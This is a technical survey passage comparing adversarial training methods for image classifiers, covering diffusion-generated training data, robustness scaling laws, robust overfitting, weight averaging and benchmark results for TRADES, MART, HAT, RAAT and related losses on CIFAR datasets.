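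Improving the quality of the synthetic images raised robust accuracy much more when the quality was poor than when it was already good. A million images with an FID of 35.54 gave 57.78% robust accuracy. Lowering the FID to 2.48 raised this to 62.81%, and lowering it further to 1.82 gave 63.35%.

More data also changed the trade-off that β controls in TRADES. With a million generated images, raising β from 2 to 5 still lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35%. Raising it from 5 to 8 lowered clean accuracy further, to 90.25%, without improving robust accuracy.

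Wang and colleagues' best model used 50 million images and reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. At their reported speed of about ten minutes per epoch on eight A100 processors, its 2,000 epochs would take about two weeks. On CIFAR-100, the same approach raised the best results achieved without outside data from 63.56% to 75.22% for clean accuracy and from 34.64% to 42.67% for robust accuracy.

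On Tiny ImageNet, much of the gain depended on outside data. A generator trained only on that dataset raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points and robust accuracy by 1.8 points, while one trained on the full ImageNet raised them by 13.6 and 9.7 points over the same baseline.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal, in addition to its generated images. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network of Wang and colleagues, this raised clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17% and robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%.

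### Scaling laws and computing cost

To find out how far more data and larger networks could go, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 models and fitted formulas to their test losses. With the constants filled in, one of these scaling laws is

$$L=0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}+\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}$$

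Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images the model sees, and $F$ the FID of the generated images. The last two terms shrink towards zero as the model and the data grow. The first term remains, and only better images can lower it. A second fit converts the loss $L$ into robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on the logit margin, giving $1.2575-0.7496L$. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about one percentage point lower.

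Their best model had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million generated images, 300 million of them unique. For images with an FID of about 1.7, the formula predicts a loss of 0.70 and a robust accuracy of about 74% under PGD. The model reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 93.68% clean accuracy.

The formula also implies that even small gains require much more compute. Compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so doubling both quadruples it. For this model, that would lower the loss by 0.020 and raise robust accuracy by only 1.5 points.

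Each step of adversarial training already takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues count the work in forward passes, where one pass runs the network once on an image. Ordinary training takes about three passes per image. Their method takes 27, of which 21 go to finding the perturbation with ten steps of PGD and six to the TRADES update. Training the best model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors, even with unlimited perfect data.

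The scaling laws showed that earlier models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. With the same training compute as the best model of Wang and colleagues, a network with less than a third as many parameters reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. Most of these runs used one real image for every seven generated ones, but one run used only generated images and still reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

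### The predicted ceiling near 90%

With perfect generated images and unlimited model size and data, the loss in the formula falls to 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With images as good as those Bartoldson and colleagues used, the limit would be about 84%. Both figures are rough because they come from extending the fitted curve far beyond any existing model.

A small human study gave a similar ceiling. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the best model. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. They did much better on the clean versions of the same images, so the small size of the photographs does not explain most of their errors.

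Bartoldson and colleagues judged from the answers of the three people and GPT-4 that, after the attack, 727 images no longer showed their original class. In most of these, no object was clearly visible. In 39%, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong class. Leaving out the 727 images raised the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The close match between the two ceilings could be partly luck. Three people who know the dataset well are a small sample, and the attack targeted a network, so an attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. Still, the altered images weaken Yang and colleagues' argument from the wide separation between classes. If a perturbation of 8/255 can turn a picture of a horse into one that people take for a dog, some possible images of the two classes are much closer together than the photographs in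 the dataset suggest.

The same problem can arise in training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks partly like a dog after the ten-step attack used in training, although its label is still "horse". They did not measure how common such images are. If they are common, they would support Balaji and colleagues' argument for giving some images a smaller budget.

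## The methods compared under the same attacks

Researchers who propose a method usually choose and train the baseline themselves, so the size of a reported gain depends partly on how good that baseline is. A fairer comparison uses the same attack on every model and matches the networks and training data as closely as possible.

### Clean and robust accuracy side by side

The table covers CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Some figures come from RobustBench, which tests finished models from many research groups. The others come from *Robust Alignment*, for which Wang, Ye and colleagues trained some models themselves ("own runs") and took most of the remaining figures from earlier papers ("collected"). WRN stands for wide residual network and is followed by the network's depth and width. PreActResNet-18 is a close variant of ResNet-18.

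| Network | Extra data | Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | Robust self-training | 89.69% | 59.53% | RobustBench |
| WRN-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | GAIRAT | 89.36% | 59.64% | RobustBench |
| WRN-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | MART | 87.50% | 56.29% | RobustBench |
| WRN-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | TRADES, improved recipe | 89.48% | 62.80% | RobustBench |
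| WRN-28-10 | 1 million synthetic | TRADES | 87.33% | 60.75% | RobustBench |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million synthetic | HAT | 88.16% | 60.97% | RobustBench |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million synthetic | SCORE | 88.61% | 61.04% | RobustBench |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | TRADES | 92.44% | 67.31% | RobustBench |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | Decoupled KL | 92.16% | 67.73% | RobustBench |
| WRN-34-10 | None | PGD-AT | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
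| WRN-34-20 | None | PGD-AT, early stopping | 85.34% | 53.42% | RobustBench |
| WRN-34-10 | None | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | RobustBench |
| ResNet-18 | None | PGD-AT | 82.92% | 46.74% | Own runs |
| ResNet-18 | None | TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | Own runs |
| ResNet-18 | None | MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | Own runs |
| ResNet-18 | None | RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | Own runs |
| PreActResNet-18 | None | PGD-AT, weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% | Collected |
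| PreActResNet-18 | None | GAIRAT | 78.70% | 37.70% | Collected |
| PreActResNet-18 | None | MAIL | 79.50% | 39.60% | Collected |
| PreActResNet-18 | None | SOVR | 81.90% | 49.40% | Collected |
| PreActResNet-18 | None | RAAT, weight averaging | 82.76% | 51.65% | Own runs |

The TRADES model trained with a million synthetic images comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. An additional attack lowers that model's robust accuracy to 60.73%. The TRADES model trained with 20 million synthetic images comes from Wang, Pang and colleagues.

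### Matched pairs on RobustBench

Some pairs of entries share a network and the same kind and amount of extra data, so the loss is one of the few remaining differences. For each pair, the next table gives the newer model's accuracies minus the older model's, in percentage points. The CIFAR-100 pairs come from the RobustBench list for that dataset.

| Pair | Dataset and network | Clean | AutoAttack |
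|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT minus robust self-training | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | −0.33 | +0.11 |
| SCORE minus TRADES | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | +1.28 | +0.29 |
| SCORE minus TRADES | CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | +0.47 | −0.90 |
| SCORE minus TRADES | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | +1.25 | −0.98 |
| SCORE minus TRADES | CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | +2.00 | −1.59 |
| HAT minus TRADES | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | +0.83 | +0.22 |
| HAT minus TRADES | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | +3.33 | +0.43 |
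| HAT minus TRADES | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | +4.63 | +0.38 |
| Decoupled KL minus TRADES | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | −0.28 | +0.42 |
| Decoupled KL minus TRADES | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | +1.27 | +0.35 |

Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 ten times on CIFAR-10 alone and obtained a robust accuracy of 54.44 ± 0.39%. With that spread, two runs would often differ by half a percentage point.

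GAIRAT's lead of 0.11 points is also smaller than the possible effect of its budget, which is 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. Between 4/255 and 8/255, the PGD-AT model of Ding and colleagues lost about 5.3 points of accuracy for each additional 1/255. At that rate, the smaller budget would raise accuracy by about half a point. The original TRADES entry also uses the smaller budget.

The SCORE pairs are less favourable to SCORE than the comparison in its own paper, where the CIFAR-100 baseline had a clean accuracy of 59.18%. On RobustBench, a model with the same recipe and network has a clean accuracy of 62.41% and higher robust accuracy than SCORE. In three of the four pairs, SCORE gained clean accuracy but lost robust accuracy, which would also happen with a lower β in TRADES.

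HAT has the largest gains in clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy does not fall in any of the three pairs. Its low β may account for some of the gain, but lowering β alone normally reduces robustness, so the helper examples or some other difference in training probably contributed. The gain on CIFAR-100 contrasts with a loss of 1.8 points in an independent comparison that used no synthetic images.

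The training recipe can matter more than any of these losses. Gowal, Qin and colleagues repeated robust self-training with the same network and the TRADES loss but a better recipe, which raised robust accuracy from 59.53% to 62.80% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. In separate tests with additional photographs, giving the unlabelled images more weight added 0.95 points of robust accuracy, a smoother activation function added 1.13, and averaging the model's parameters added 0.73. Together these account for most of the 3.3-point gain.

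### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that prolonged adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy, an effect they called robust overfitting. Ordinary image classifiers, by contrast, usually improve or at least do not get worse with longer training. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of a PGD-AT model under ten-step PGD reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on perturbed training images kept falling.

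Robust accuracy also fell from its peak on other datasets, by 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet, where the budget was 4/255. TRADES overfitted too, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%. Larger networks had higher peaks but still lost robustness afterwards.

Early stopping avoids the decline by keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. With this change alone, PGD-AT reached 57.7% under 20-step PGD, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang, Xing and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose that checkpoint, which can inflate the result. But when they used 1,000 held-out training images instead, the robust accuracy of a smaller network fell by only 0.2 points.

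The attack used to choose a checkpoint also matters. Wang, Ye and colleagues use ten-step PGD, as does *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), which notes that this keeps the test attacks out of the selection. But PGD may favour a checkpoint with masked gradients, as with the unstable TRADES runs.

The early-stopped PGD-AT model on RobustBench has 53.42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 44.04% for the original PGD-AT entry, but its network is twice as wide, which accounts for some of the difference. In a more closely matched test by Gowal, Qin and colleagues, TRADES still had about one point higher robust accuracy than early-stopped PGD-AT. They narrowed this gap to 0.1 points by raising PGD-AT's training attack budget to 9.6/255 while still testing at 8/255. The resulting model had 51.81% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher than that of TRADES.

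The cause of robust overfitting is still uncertain. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* attributes it to excessive memorisation of one-hot labels, which assign a probability of 1 to the true class even for images that are ambiguous to the model. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies, including mixup and penalties on large parameters, but only additional unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping, raising the peak robust accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 from 53.3% to 59.8%.

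### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the model's parameters and updates it slowly after each training step:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the current set of parameters and $\theta'$ is the averaged set, which the finished model uses. The "weights" are the network's parameters, not the instance weights. With τ = 0.995, a parameter with an average of 0.50 and a current value of 0.60 gets a new average of 0.5005, so brief fluctuations in training have little effect on the final model.

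In experiments by Gowal, Qin and colleagues, averaging model weights raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points without extra data, slightly more than the 1.11 points from replacing PGD-AT with TRADES. Robust accuracy also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the choice of checkpoint matters less. Averaging needs no additional attacks and works with any of the losses.

A new loss should therefore be compared with a baseline that uses both early stopping and weight averaging. These are now common, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), for example, combines them with TRADES as standard techniques.

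### Rerun and copied figures in the RAAT tables

Wang, Ye and colleagues ran each baseline in their main comparison three times with the same recipe. On the ResNet-18, RAAT had the highest clean and robust accuracy. The result was less clear on a WRN-28-10:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| MART | 82.78% | 50.89% |
| RAAT | 87.54% | 51.76% |

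RAAT kept the clean accuracy of PGD-AT and almost matched the robust accuracy of TRADES. This combination is useful, but RAAT's gain over PGD-AT under AutoAttack was a modest 0.8 points.

RAAT's advantage in the ResNet-18 results depends on the baselines chosen. In other papers, Kanai and colleagues' PGD-AT model was as robust as RAAT, though its clean accuracy was two points lower, and Pang, Lin and colleagues' TRADES model with squared error was 1.5 points more robust than RAAT at nearly the same clean accuracy. The training recipes differ, so these results do not show that squared error is the better method.

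For each rival method in the PreActResNet-18 comparison, Wang, Ye and colleagues used the best result from its original paper, an earlier paper by two of the group or, where available, their own rerun. The robust accuracies for GAIRAT, MAIL and SOVR are identical to those Kanai and colleagues had already measured, so they were almost certainly copied. This matters most for MAIL, because Kanai and colleagues may not have used its original settings.

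Copied figures can also be inconsistent. One table in *Robust Alignment* lists MAIL at 60.74% clean and 22.44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Another lists it at 46.50% and 16.70% with the closely related PreActResNet-18. The 14-point gap in clean accuracy is far larger than any difference the tables are meant to show.

The fairest test in the PreActResNet-18 table compares RAAT with ReBAT, an earlier method whose code and weight averaging RAAT reuses. ReBAT had 82.09% clean accuracy and 50.72% robust accuracy. RAAT was 0.7 percentage points higher on clean accuracy and 0.9 points higher on robust accuracy. Compared with PGD-AT plus weight averaging, RAAT's robust accuracy was 1.8 points higher, but its clean accuracy was 0.7 points lower.

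### What each method changes and what it costs

All of these methods find training perturbations with a PGD-style attack and produce a single ordinary network, so they add no compute when the trained model classifies an image. Training compute depends mostly on the number of attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues count an attack step as 2 forward passes and a parameter update as 3, for each image involved. By this count, PGD-AT with ten attack steps takes the equivalent of 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 forward passes per image.

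| Method | Part of the loss it changes | Approximate cost per image | Result under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Adds a penalty; main loss on the clean image | 27 | About one point above early-stopped PGD-AT, with lower clean accuracy |
| MART | Main loss and a weighted penalty | 26 | No consistent gain over TRADES |
| SCORE | Measure of distance | 27 with TRADES | Higher clean accuracy; robustness rises or falls |
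| Decoupled KL | Gradients of the penalty | 27 | Robustness up by about 0.4 points in matched pairs |
| GAIRAT, MAIL | Instance weights | 23 | Robustness falls without extra data |
| SOVR | Loss function for hard images | 23 | Robustness up by 0.6 to 2.9 points over PGD-AT |
| HAT | Adds helper examples to TRADES | 31 | Clean accuracy usually rises; robustness similar |
| RAAT | Perturbation size and a penalty | At least 70 | Robustness up by about one point over PGD-AT |
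| Robust self-training | Training data | 27, for many more images | Large gains in both accuracies |

RAAT needs a lot of computation because it runs two full attacks and a weak one for each image. The same computation could train a network with PGD-AT for three times as long, or train a larger one, and a comparison at equal computation would have to allow for this. The estimate assumes ten steps for each attack. Wang, Ye and colleagues name computational efficiency as a goal for future work.

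*A Guide to Robust Generalization* notes that memory use also becomes a problem when TRADES is applied to large networks, because existing implementations store the forward passes for both the clean and the perturbed image at once.

### What combined scores hide

Many papers rank methods by a single number. Wang, Ye and colleagues use both the ordinary mean of clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $A$ and their harmonic mean:

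$$M=\frac{C+A}{2},\qquad H=\frac{2CA}{C+A}$$

*On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) recommends the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy because it falls sharply when either is very low. RobustBench's ordinarily trained WRN-28-10, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, has an arithmetic mean of 47.4 but a harmonic mean of 0.

The ordinary mean weights clean and robust accuracy equally, as if half of all inputs were under attack. In the harmonic mean, a small gain in robust accuracy $A$ counts $(C/A)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in clean accuracy $C$. With RAAT's ResNet-18 figures, this ratio is about three on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. The harmonic mean's weighting therefore changes with the dataset, for reasons unrelated to what a user needs.

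The ordinary and harmonic means of clean and robust accuracy can rank two models differently. Gowal, Qin and colleagues tried different losses inside the training attack. PGD-AT with a KL attack had 88.21% clean and 48.53% robust accuracy, while TRADES with a cross-entropy attack had 83.01% and 52.76%. PGD-AT has the higher ordinary mean (68.4 against 67.9), but TRADES has the higher harmonic mean (64.5 against 62.6).

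If all errors matter equally, the better choice depends on the share of inputs under attack. PGD-AT makes fewer errors here if that share is below 55%. By the same calculation, RobustBench's ordinary WRN-28-10 makes fewer errors than the robust self-training model if the share is below 8%. A user who faces a determined attacker may care only about robust accuracy.

A single score also shows a method at only one setting, although parameters such as β can be varied. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) varies the penalty weight in TRADES and plots the resulting clean and robust accuracies. In that plot, TRADES could not match the clean accuracy of DBAT, the paper's own method, without losing almost all of its robustness. Such curves are more informative than single scores because readers can compare the methods' clean accuracy at the same level of robustness.

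*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) keeps clean and robust accuracy separate and measures how much clean accuracy robust models lose relative to ordinary networks. For the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points below that of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture. Among models with an exact architectural match, the smallest gap was 2.2 points. On CIFAR-100 the average gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 with exact matches only. Comparisons among robust models, like those in the RAAT tables, do not measure this remaining gap.

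### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Most of these comparisons start from random parameters, but many practitioners now adapt a pretrained network. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) tests the older losses in this setting. It fine-tunes ViT-B, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It compares updating all parameters with updating only about 5% of them, chosen for their large gradients in adversarial training.

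| Loss | Clean, all parameters | AutoAttack, all parameters | Clean, about 5% | AutoAttack, about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.04% | 41.16% | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| TRADES | 86.24% | 41.38% | 87.00% | 41.04% |
| MART | 75.91% | 44.73% | 70.68% | 40.50% |

When all parameters were updated, TRADES had slightly higher clean and robust accuracy than PGD-AT. MART's robust accuracy was over three points higher than either, but its clean accuracy was at least nine points lower. With sparse updates, MART had the lowest clean and robust accuracy. The ranking of the losses therefore depends on how the model is fine-tuned as well as on the network.

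Pretraining alone did not produce high robustness. Despite its 85 million parameters, the fully fine-tuned ViT-B trained with PGD-AT was less robust than the ResNet-18 that Wang, Ye and colleagues trained from scratch (41.16% against 46.74%). The ViT-B was fine-tuned for only 40 epochs, so a different training recipe might narrow the gap.

In 2025, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared PGD-AT and TRADES on 40 pretrained networks and six small datasets. It used the same training attack for both losses and ranked the models on clean images, three types of attack and common distortions such as blur. TRADES did better overall, and its advantage grew with network size. The two losses performed about equally on attention-based networks such as ViT, consistent with the small difference between them on ViT-B.

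*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* also fine-tunes a pretrained network, EfficientNet-B2, with TRADES and MART. The larger comparisons do not include GAIRAT, MAIL, SOVR, SCORE, decoupled KL or RAAT, so they do not show whether the gains from these newer losses carry over to pretrained models.
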